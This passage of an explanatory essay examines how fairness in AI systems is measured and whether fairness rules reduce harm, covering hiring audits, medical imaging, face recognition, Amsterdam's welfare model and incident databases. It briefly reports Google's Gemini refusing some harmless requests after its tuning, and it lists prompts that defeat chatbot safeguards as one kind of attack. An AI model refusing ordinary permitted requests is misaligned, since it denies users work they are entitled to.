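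The impact ratio is demographic parity expressed as a fraction. It is appealing because an employer needs to know only who applied and who got through. Counting wrongly rejected applicants would require knowing how they would have done in the job. An employer could estimate this roughly by having people assess a random sample of the rejected applications without seeing the tool's decisions.

For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, New York's auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Gerchick and colleagues object that measures like this don't represent how employers use the tools. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio of those shares is 1, but an employer who interviews only the ten highest scorers might still interview no women.

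Equalised odds compares error rates, so it would expose the tool in the table. But any test that reports only the gap between groups can pass a system that fails everyone equally. *Predictive frameworks for youth basketball* describes a model meant to identify young athletes at high risk of injury. It missed every high-risk athlete in the test data, regardless of sex or age. Its equalised odds gap was 0.05 percentage points between the sexes and 1.7 points between age groups. These gaps would look excellent in a compliance report, but the paper warns that they do not demonstrate fairness. A requirement to report each group's error rates as well as the gap would have revealed the failure.

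### How many people a test needs

An error rate measured on a sample is only an estimate. If the measured rate is e and the sample has n people, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n)

If a system makes errors on 10% of 100 people tested, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 16%. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 384 people, because halving it requires roughly four times the sample. To measure the gap between two groups to within 3 points, an auditor would need about 768 people in each group, because both rates are uncertain.

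The impact ratio is no more precise. By a standard approximation, the ratio of 0.8 from 100 men and 100 women has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.59 to 1.09, so the tool might select women much less often than men or slightly more often.

Each error rate is based on only some of the people in a sample. To estimate how often a model misses a disease, an auditor needs patients who have it, and a small group may include very few. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston and set aside 15% for testing. Black women account for 9.3% of the collection and Asian women for 1.5%, and 3.4% of all the X-rays show a collapsed lung. If collapsed lungs are equally common in every group, the test set contains about 170 such X-rays from Black women and 27 from Asian women. For a model that misses 10%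 of collapsed lungs, the margins of error would be about 4.5 and 11 percentage points, respectively. Dividing the groups again by age would leave very few X-rays of collapsed lungs in each.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, encountered this problem with a model that predicts deaths after surgery at hospitals for American veterans. Their first test set contained roughly 34,000 operations, but over 90% were on men and only about 1% of patients died, so it probably included fewer than 30 deaths among women. The share of deaths the model identified was 8.6 percentage points higher among women than among men, with a 95% interval from 22.5 points lower to 21.5 points higher. Reporting "no significant difference between the sexes" would have been accurate but nearly useless, because the test could not rule out a large difference in either direction.

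Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If a system is perfectly fair and an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A rule that sets a maximum gap for every combination of race, sex and age would therefore need to specify how certain a finding has to be. Otherwise companies will be penalised for chance results in small groups, or will escape penalties for real gaps that nobody can prove.

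### Missing groups and missing audits

Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and auditors usually can't include them in the ratio of selection rates. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. Another 200 applicants didn't state their sex, and the tool selected 50 of them. If all 200 were women, the true ratio would be 0.77. In the worst case, where the 50 selected were men and the other 150 were women, it would be 0.59.

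Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find under the New York law up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. They found that many of the tools could breach the four-fifths rule once they allowed for missing data of this kind. This means the audits can't rule out bias, though it doesn't show that the tools are biased. Auditors could show the uncertainty by reporting the best and worst possible ratios alongside the calculated one.

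According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also let an employer leave out certain historical data, such as particular periods, if it discloses the omission, and let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. With samples as noisy as those above, someone who can choose between several periods can probably find one in which the ratio looks good.

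Employers may also decide not to publish. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. A company with a bad ratio might be better off risking the fine than publishing evidence against itself, which is another reason to distrust the high published ratios.

It is hard even to tell whether a published tool has improved, because the city keeps no public register of audits. Gerchick and colleagues also noticed employers and auditors posting each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier figures.

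### From one hospital or city to another

The results of even a large and complete test may not hold at the next place that uses the system. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, varying the disease, the method and the groups whose results they tried to equalise. They measured how much more often each model missed disease in one group than in another, first in Boston and then on a combined set of X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

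Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere too, but fairness carried over much less reliably. For gaps between age groups in detecting fluid around the lungs, the correlation between Boston and elsewhere was 0.98, so models that were fair in Boston stayed fair elsewhere. In 5 of the 16 combinations of disease and group, the correlation was negative, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. In three more it was positive but weak.

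In one case, Yang and colleagues trained a model on X-rays from Stanford to identify patients with nothing wrong, then tested it in Boston. At Stanford, the rates at which it wrongly cleared sick women and sick men differed by only 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, the rate was 3.2 points higher for women. It had risen by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men (the figures are rounded). The model could therefore have met a strict fairness requirement at Stanford and still missed more disease in women in Boston. Yang and colleagues note that the FDA does not require developers to test such models at outside hospitals.

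This is partly because some measures depend on how common the disease is. Suppose a screening tool misses 20% of sick patients and flags 10% of healthy ones in both groups, and 20% of each group is sick. It flags 24% of each group and satisfies all three measures of fairness. At a second hospital, 40% of group B is sick. If the tool's error rates stay the same, it now flags 38% of group B and still 24% of group A, so demographic parity fails. Predictive parity also fails, because 84% of flagged patients in group B are sick, compared with 67% in group A.

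*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that when only the base rates change, measures based on error rates stay exactly the same, while demographic parity can fail even if the model is unchanged. Experiments in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* are consistent with this. After a change in base rates, the demographic parity gap in models trained for that measure grew from 2 to 19 points, while the equalised odds gap in models trained for equal error rates fell from 5 to 3.

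This favours equalised odds for a system that will be used in many places, but the proof assumes that data from sick patients in a given group have the same distribution everywhere. Yang and colleagues found that the images also differed significantly between hospitals, and the gaps that did not carry over in their study were in error rates.

The researchers did find a way to choose models that are fairer on outside data. A network trained to find disease also picks up signs of a patient's race, sex and age, and they measured how accurately these could be predicted from its internal features. Across 42 combinations of outside data set, disease and group, the models that carried the least of this information had smaller gaps on average than the models that had looked fairest in Boston. Later work casts doubt on this as a general test. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies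 for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Desai and Glocker (2026) found that the early layers of a large X-ray model contained the least information about race but produced the largest gaps.

Retraining a model for a new setting doesn't necessarily remove disparities. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* found that retraining made a model that predicts prolonged opioid use more accurate in a second health system, but disparities persisted for Hispanic patients and for those with severe coexisting illnesses.

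Fairness can also change over time at the same hospitals. Davis and colleagues trained models on veterans' operations from 2013 and followed them through 1.6 million more operations up to 2023. Gaps between groups shifted over the decade. Updates meant to keep the models accurate for patients as a whole closed the gaps in some periods and widened them in others. Routine updates could therefore make a fair model unfair, and the hospital would not notice unless it checked each group again after every update.

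A maximum unfairness score that a regulator sets for one city may not suit another, because even a fair system's score depends partly on the city's geography. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, tested whether one limit could apply everywhere, using simulated cities where they knew which systems were fair. They measured how much worse people in areas with more members of a protected group fared than similar people elsewhere. Even a fair system scores above zero on this measure, because outcomes cluster in some neighbourhoods for legitimate reasons, such as the local job market, and some of those neighbourhoods will happen to be home to the protected group.

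In this simulation, the researchers set their thresholds so that the audit would mistakenly flag 5% of fair systems. When they used a threshold from a different population, it flagged up to 21.0%. Setting the threshold separately for each population reduced this to between 3.4% and 6.2%, but the audit then detected only 22.4% of the unfair systems, down from 27.4%.

Someone also has to decide how much variation between neighbourhoods is legitimate, and more data can't settle that. An insurer has good reason to charge more for flood cover near a river, but a lender has no good reason to mark down everyone in a poor district. Jafta and colleagues want regulators to decide this before they look at the outcomes, because anyone who decides afterwards can choose whether the system passes.

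### What bias benchmarks for language models measure

A language model has no single decision to compare across groups, since it may write a reference letter one minute and summarise a medical file the next. Developers often use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items, to look for stereotypes instead. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, describe several popular ones:

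- **WinoBias** asks whom a pronoun refers to in sentences like "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients." A biased model does better when the right answer fits the stereotype.
- **BBQ** asks questions about people after giving very little information, such as whether a girl or a boy is better at maths.
- **CrowS-Pairs** compares how likely a model finds two versions of a sentence, for instance that people who live in trailer parks, or in mansions, are alcoholics.
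- **StereoSet** measures how likely a model is to follow a sentence about a group with a stereotyped one.

Companies have used such results as evidence of progress. Anthropic, for example, reported an improvement on BBQ between its first two Claude models. People rarely ask a chatbot which of two strangers is better at maths, so Lum and colleagues tested whether benchmarks predict what models do in more ordinary tasks. They had seven models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary software users, and short texts for people learning English, each about someone in one of 40 occupations. Then they counted how often the person was male or female.

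They scored the results in three ways. "Skew" is the average lean towards men. "Neutrality" is the average distance from an even split, in either direction. "Stereotype" is how closely the sexes match the usual pattern for each job. The choice of score matters here as well, because half the occupations on the list are mostly male and half mostly female. A model that made every carpenter a man and every nurse a woman would therefore have no skew but the worst possible scores on the other two.

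Of the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three benchmark measures. But it was the least biased in only two of the nine comparisons on writing tasks, fewer than the three expected from picking a size at random. The four Google models showed a similar pattern. Results also differed between writing tasks, so a model that wrote balanced bedtime stories did not necessarily write balanced language exercises.

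All seven models are several generations old, and the study covers only one kind of bias, so benchmarks may predict the behaviour of current models better. The writing tasks also differ from decisions that can cause accidents, since an unbalanced set of bedtime stories reinforces a stereotype but doesn't lead to anyone being refused a loan. A bank that uses a language model to summarise loan applications could test for unfair refusals more directly. It could change only the name on a few thousand past applications, have the model summarise both versions, show each version to a different group of loan officers, and compare the two groups' approval rates.

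## Do fairness requirements reduce harm to the people they protect?

Measuring differences between groups has sometimes led developers to reduce errors for the group their system served badly. One of the best-documented cases comes from American hospitals.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are limited, so they use commercial software to identify the patients with the greatest need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores from one widely used algorithm with the medical records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

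At the 97th percentile of the program's risk scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. The program did not use race. Its developer had trained it to predict medical costs, and Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients because they had less access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

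A fairness test using the program's own label would have found little wrong, because the program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The researchers found the disparity only because they could compare the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results. A rule requiring developers to compare error rates therefore also needs to specify what counts as an error.

To test the label's effect, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients and changed only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model scored in the top 3%.

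| What the model predicts | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, and the selected group also accounted for more of the population's illness. If the number of places were fixed, some white patients would lose theirs, but the places would go to sicker people on average.

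The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. After it and the researchers replaced the cost label with one that combined health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This is strong evidence that the scores improved, but it doesn't show whether patients' health did, because the manufacturer had only planned to include the change in a later version.

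Doctors had corrected very little of the bias. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, not significantly different from the 18.3% expected if they had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have made the group 26.9% Black.

Later work suggests that such checks can be done with little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses data on 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, to identify the least biased of the three labels. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the same case and examines how the choice of inputs can also increase the harm from a biased label.

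### Face analysis after Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested three companies' programs for guessing whether a face is male or female. The test used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men and much worse on darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, after the results became public.

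| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first test | Errors on darker-skinned women, second test |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |

Overall errors fell too, so the companies had not closed the gap by making results worse for other groups. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women. This suggests that the first audit caused much of the improvement, since general progress in the field would have helped all five companies. However, the three audited companies knew what kind of test to expect, and no law required them to act.

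Police use face recognition programs to search databases for a particular face. A false positive occurs when a search for someone who isn't in the database returns somebody else. In 2019 NIST, the US standards agency, found that most face recognition algorithms performed differently across demographic groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, shows how much products still vary. In one example, the false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for eastern European women. In another, no group's rate was more than three times that of eastern European women.

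The test database contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women as eastern European women. This gives a program more chances of a false match, but it can't explain most of a 200-fold gap. A police force could avoid much of the disparity by buying a different product, if someone publishes the measurements.

Wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition have continued. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen in recent years. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the woman spent six months in jail. Her complaint alleges that police in North Dakota treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reports that police in Florida made the mistake alleged in her complaint.

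A policy against relying on face recognition matches alone doesn't necessarily prevent wrongful arrests. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio over a bad cheque. He later showed that he had not been at the bank. According to his complaint, the department's policy already treated matches only as leads. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective go ahead.

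A fairness requirement for the algorithm could reduce false matches in the groups that suffer most of them, but it would not make police officers check an alibi. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* also attributes the harm to both technical errors and the way people use these systems.

### Pedestrians and blood oxygen

Differences in accuracy between groups can also cause physical injury. *Bias Behind the Wheel*, by Xinyue Li and colleagues, tested eight programs for detecting pedestrians and found that they missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. The tests used still photographs. A car's cameras take many successive images of a pedestrian, and the car may also have radar, so the results don't show how many more children cars would hit. But they do show that carmakers should test how the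 whole vehicle responds to children.

Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, show how a weak testing rule can fail. Most don't use machine learning, but they have a long record. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues studied patients whose oximeters read 92% to 96%, a fairly safe level. Blood tests showed that oxygen was actually below 88%, which is dangerously low, for 11.7% of these readings in Black patients and 3.6% in white patients.

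The US Food and Drug Administration had already been asking manufacturers to include people with dark skin in their tests. Its 2013 guidance called for at least ten participants, of whom at least two, or 15% if that was more, should have dark skin. Two people are far too few to reveal an error of this kind, so a manufacturer could follow the guidance, report that it had tested for group differences, and still sell a device that missed a dangerous condition three times as often in Black patients. In January 2025 the agency proposed tests with at least 150 participants and a much better spread of skin tones.

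### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ran the fullest practical test of these ideas in its welfare department. Caseworkers read each application for benefits and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit applicants' homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the applications with errors, and avoid bias.

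Amsterdam followed nearly all the usual advice. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable model that adds up a curve for each input, and left out sex, nationality and age. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the consulting firm Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and a personal data commission all approved the project. A council of 15 benefit recipients and advocates opposed it. The city used fewer inputs in response to their objections, but in March 2022 the council asked it to stop the project.

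The model scored applicants on 15 inputs, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. It was trained on 3,400 past investigations. To test it, the city ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022, and investigators rechecked the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes four ways to compare how the first model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

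| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse. The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. By that measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one to be wrongly flagged for investigation.

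To correct this, the city reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence than others. Among people who had been worth investigating, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the opposite for people who had not been worth investigating. The gap almost disappeared when the city tested the retrained model on the same past applications. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

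The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023, and a flag could lead to a real investigation.

| Who or what did the screening | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, past applications | About equal | Men |
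| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Smart Check also flagged more people than caseworkers had, instead of fewer, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project cost the city roughly €535,000.

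Lighthouse Reports explains part of the failure. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so the model predicted far too many problems. Raising the cut-off could have fixed this, but the mismatch would not explain why the bias changed direction.

The reversal could partly be due to chance. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, a relative difference of 22%. The gap would be 2.2 points, with a margin of error of about 3.1 points. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the gap would only just exceed its margin of error. Even so, the city had no good evidence that the model was fair. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination.

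### Was stopping it a success?

Amsterdam's fairness checks prevented harm that a full launch would have caused. The city had decided in advance to monitor bias and performance, and it withdrew the model when it did poorly on both. Other Dutch authorities had used such systems for years without comparable checks. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. In the national childcare benefits scandal, which also involved an algorithm, the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years.

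It was mainly the live pilot that revealed the model's problems. If the rules had required only a bias test before launch, the reweighted model would have passed. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in a public register, lists the model as out of use but still includes the claims that it treats groups more equally than the existing process and chooses cases better than staff. Those claims were reasonable before the pilot, but its results contradicted them.

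The readable model seems to have contributed less. It let outsiders see how the 15 inputs affected a score, which made scrutiny easier. But comparing errors between groups exposed the bias, and nobody reading the model's curves foresaw that the bias would change direction.

Reweighting to correct one gap also made another worse. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the reweighted model put them at a greater disadvantage. The city had not tested for this. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that equal results by nationality could conceal unfair treatment of smaller groups, such as migrant women.

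The requirement stopped a bad replacement for the caseworkers but did not improve the existing process, so applicants were no better off than before Smart Check. The city went back to caseworkers, although its own analysis had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch nationals, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. De Koning and others had wanted another 12 months to improve the model, and with a higher cut-off it might have become better than the caseworkers.

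Hilde Weerts, quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that people can only really establish discrimination once it has happened. If she is right, a small pilot with a clear stopping rule is one of the better ways to limit how many people it harms.

### How equality can add errors

Reweighting in Amsterdam was at least meant to help the group the model treated worse. Other methods reach equality by levelling down. Suppose a screening system misses 10% of the 1,000 sick people in group A and 20% of the 1,000 in group B. A rule requiring equal miss rates would allow any of the changes below.

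| | Missed in group A | Missed in group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Both rates at 20% | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Both rates at 15% | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Both rates at 10% | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Equalising at 20% adds 100 missed cases and helps nobody. A developer need not intend this result. A common method trains a model to minimise

average error + λ × (gap between groups)

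where λ is a number that sets how heavily gaps count. Moving group A from 10% to 20% raises the average error by 0.05 and removes a gap of 0.10. Whenever λ is above 0.5, the training process will therefore prefer 400 missed cases to 300, unless it can find a way to improve group B. Group B may be hard to improve because the data on it are poor, and then the easiest way to close the gap is to do worse on group A.

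Several experiments have found that fairness methods can make a model perform worse for the groups they are meant to protect. When Stephen Pfohl and colleagues (2021) penalised differences between groups in models that predict patients' risks, nearly all measures of performance within the groups got worse. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), Haoran Zhang and colleagues found that methods which achieved equality did so by making results worse for every group. Dominik Zietlow and colleagues (2022) found the same with other kinds of images, where many methods harmed even the most disadvantaged group, though their own technique, which created additional training images, improved that group's results.

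Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell (2023) proposed requiring a minimum level of performance for every group. In the example above, a maximum miss rate of 12% would require the system to find at least 80 more sick people in group B, and missing more sick people in group A would not help the developer comply. However, there may be no available system that can meet the limit. A hospital might then have to give up a tool that still finds 80% of sick people in group B, which would be worse for group B if doctors alone find fewer.

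### Loans that lower credit scores

A constraint can also harm the people it is meant to help after they receive a favourable decision. Lydia Liu and colleagues examined this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). In their simulations, a borrower who repays a loan gains 75 points on a credit score and one who defaults loses 150. For a borrower who repays with probability p, the expected change is

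75p − 150(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is more than two thirds. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment, it breaks even at p = 0.8. Left alone, it will refuse people with a 75% chance of repaying, although a loan would raise their scores by about 19 points on average.

A fairness constraint helps these people if it makes the bank approve them. But demographic parity may require the bank to approve so many people in the poorer group that some have only a 60% chance of repaying, and those borrowers' scores will fall by an average of 15 points. Liu and colleagues proved that either demographic parity or equal opportunity can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on the group's scores and the bank's costs.

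A constraint is also more likely to help people in the poorer group if the bank underestimates how often they repay. The model covers only one round of lending and leaves out what borrowers do with the money, so it can't predict the effect of any particular law. It does show that a regulator should track defaults after approvals change, because equal approval rates could hide growing debt.

### Images of people and decisions about job applicants

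In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people. Some users who asked for historical figures had received images of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google had tuned the product to show a range of people, partly to avoid the stereotypes common in earlier image generators. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior executive at Google, explained that the tuning did not account for cases where showing a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

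Google had adopted this fairness rule itself, and the episode was more embarrassing than dangerous, but the same problem could matter elsewhere. The rule concerned how varied the people in the images were, and it applied even where variety made an image inaccurate. A test that measured only variety would have scored these images highly.

Developers who correct a language model used in hiring can make a similar mistake if they assume they know the direction of its bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave models CVs that differed only in details suggesting race or sex. With simple instructions, telling a model not to discriminate worked well. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the employer and an instruction to select only the best candidates, interview rates differed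 by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

Stronger instructions did not reliably remove the gaps. Karvonen and Marks had more success when they identified patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race and sex, and neutralised them while the models ran. This usually reduced the gaps to below 1 point, and always to below 2.5, with little effect on the models' other abilities. The method requires access to a model's internals, so an employer that rents a model through the internet would have to rely on the vendor to apply it.

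These models are now several generations old, so the size of the gaps may be out of date, but the lesson about testing is more lasting. An audit with simple prompts would have passed models that discriminated when given realistic prompts, and a company that assumed a bias against women and corrected for it would have widened the actual gap.

Leaving the final choice to a recruiter does not reliably prevent biased hiring. In a 2025 experiment at the University of Washington, Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates with AI recommendations. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. They followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand reduced the bias by 13%.

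### Requiring measurement or requiring equality

The largest improvements in these cases came after someone measured errors by group and a developer then looked for the cause. The hospital software needed a different label, and the face analysis programs needed to work better on darker-skinned women. A fixed limit on the gap between groups would not have identified either remedy. These cases somewhat overstate the value of measurement, because researchers choose interesting systems to audit and successful repairs attract attention. A measurement rule can also achieve very little when employers may decide whether it applies to them, as happened with New York's hiring audits.

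British police tried both approaches on the same system. Officers make about 25,000 searches a month of some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Public bodies in Britain have a legal duty to consider equality, but the duty sets no maximum gap in error rates between groups. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the system. At one of the lower settings, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

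*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the technology was biased and raised the similarity score a photograph needed to count as a potential match. The change greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change a month later.

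At 25,000 searches a month, the stricter setting would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a potential match. Some of the lost matches would have pointed to innocent people and others to offenders. If false positives were as rare in police work as in the laboratory, most of the lost matches would have been correct. But police often search with blurred or otherwise unsuitable images, so the proportion of correct matches could be quite different. Without knowing that proportion, neither the forces nor their critics could show which setting caused less harm.

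Measurement did lead the Home Office to buy a new and better algorithm. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that it can search accurately at settings with no significant variation between groups. But publicity came late, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data, learned of the bias more than a year after the police chiefs did, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

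The old problems remained in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises an official inspection that still found bias in the algorithm. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on matches. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, but nobody knows how many innocent people officers questioned. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced that the government plans to create an independent watchdog.

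If the watchdog required equal false positive rates, police could comply by loosening the setting for white suspects until the program wrongly matched 5.5% of them too. A maximum rate for every group would prevent that. Publishing the number of correct matches lost at each setting would show how many police would lose under a given limit.

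## What do records of past AI failures show?

Audits and experiments cover only the systems that somebody chose to test. Incident records start with people who have already been harmed, so researchers can also use them to ask whether an explainability or fairness requirement would have helped.

### Six ways AI causes harm

Hoffmann used the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of press reports about harm and near misses. By October 2025 it held more than 1,200 incidents. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms of harm by closely studying over 200 of them, then checked the scheme on a random sample of 200.

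| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | A user turns an ordinary system to harmful ends | Criminals writing malware with a chatbot |
| Attack | Someone interferes with a system | Prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards |
| AI failure | A system makes errors, malfunctions, gets worse or gives biased output | Arkansas's home-care algorithm |
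| Failure of human oversight | The person supervising a system does not correct it | The voice check on English tests |
| Integration harm | A working system does damage in the place where it is used | Starbucks software that gave staff unpredictable shifts |

AI failure was by far the most common mechanism, linked to 89 of the 200 incidents, though some incidents involved more than one mechanism. The category includes bias, so the figure fits the broad reading of "accident". Hoffmann does not say how many of the 89 would count as accidents on the narrow reading. Oversight failures and integration harm are usually accidents too.

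Explainability and fairness requirements could plausibly prevent some AI failures, but they are much less relevant to integration harm, which comes from how a system fits into the work around it. In Chicago, a gunshot detection system sent police out about 70 times a day. A 2024 evaluation found that officers then reached emergency callers more slowly and were less likely to make an arrest. Even perfect explanations of the alerts would not have made more officers available for those calls.

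Explanations can also fail when an operator has good reason not to act on them. NarxCare scores patients' risk of opioid misuse. Many American states require doctors to consult it before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some the police can see the data without a warrant. Hoffmann describes doctors who rely heavily on the scores because they fear losing their licences, and patients in real pain who go without medicine as a result. An explanation might show a doctor that a score is wrong, but it wouldn't make overriding the score any less risky for her.

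### Why incident counts are not accident rates

To calculate an accident rate, one needs to know how many accidents happened and how much people used the system. Press-based databases supply neither. The number of incidents they record depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses × accident rate × share of accidents that reach the database

Suppose people use a type of system three times as much, each use is half as likely to cause an accident, and journalists report twice the share of its accidents. The database will then record three times as many incidents, even though the system has become safer to use.

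*Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo's driverless taxis in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, while crashes per mile fell. Anyone could see that the rate fell because the mileage was known. Outsiders seldom know how many decisions hiring or benefits software makes, so they can seldom calculate its failure rate.

The mix of incidents also reflects what journalists choose to cover. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds the same limit in the OECD's database, the other main one. How a database collects its cases also makes a large difference. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database and 7,027 from the OECD's.

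There is also no agreed way to count repeat incidents, or harm that one model causes to many people. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists both as unsolved problems in the field. For example, the AI Incident Database has a single entry for Arkansas's algorithm, regardless of how many people lost care.

Sidhu and colleagues also point out that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but that no widely adopted system does this for AI. This gap particularly affects the evidence on explanations. If a doctor reads an explanation, notices a mistake and overrules the model, nobody is harmed and the press doesn't report it. Incident databases will therefore miss most of the accidents that explanations prevent but record some that explanations fail to prevent.

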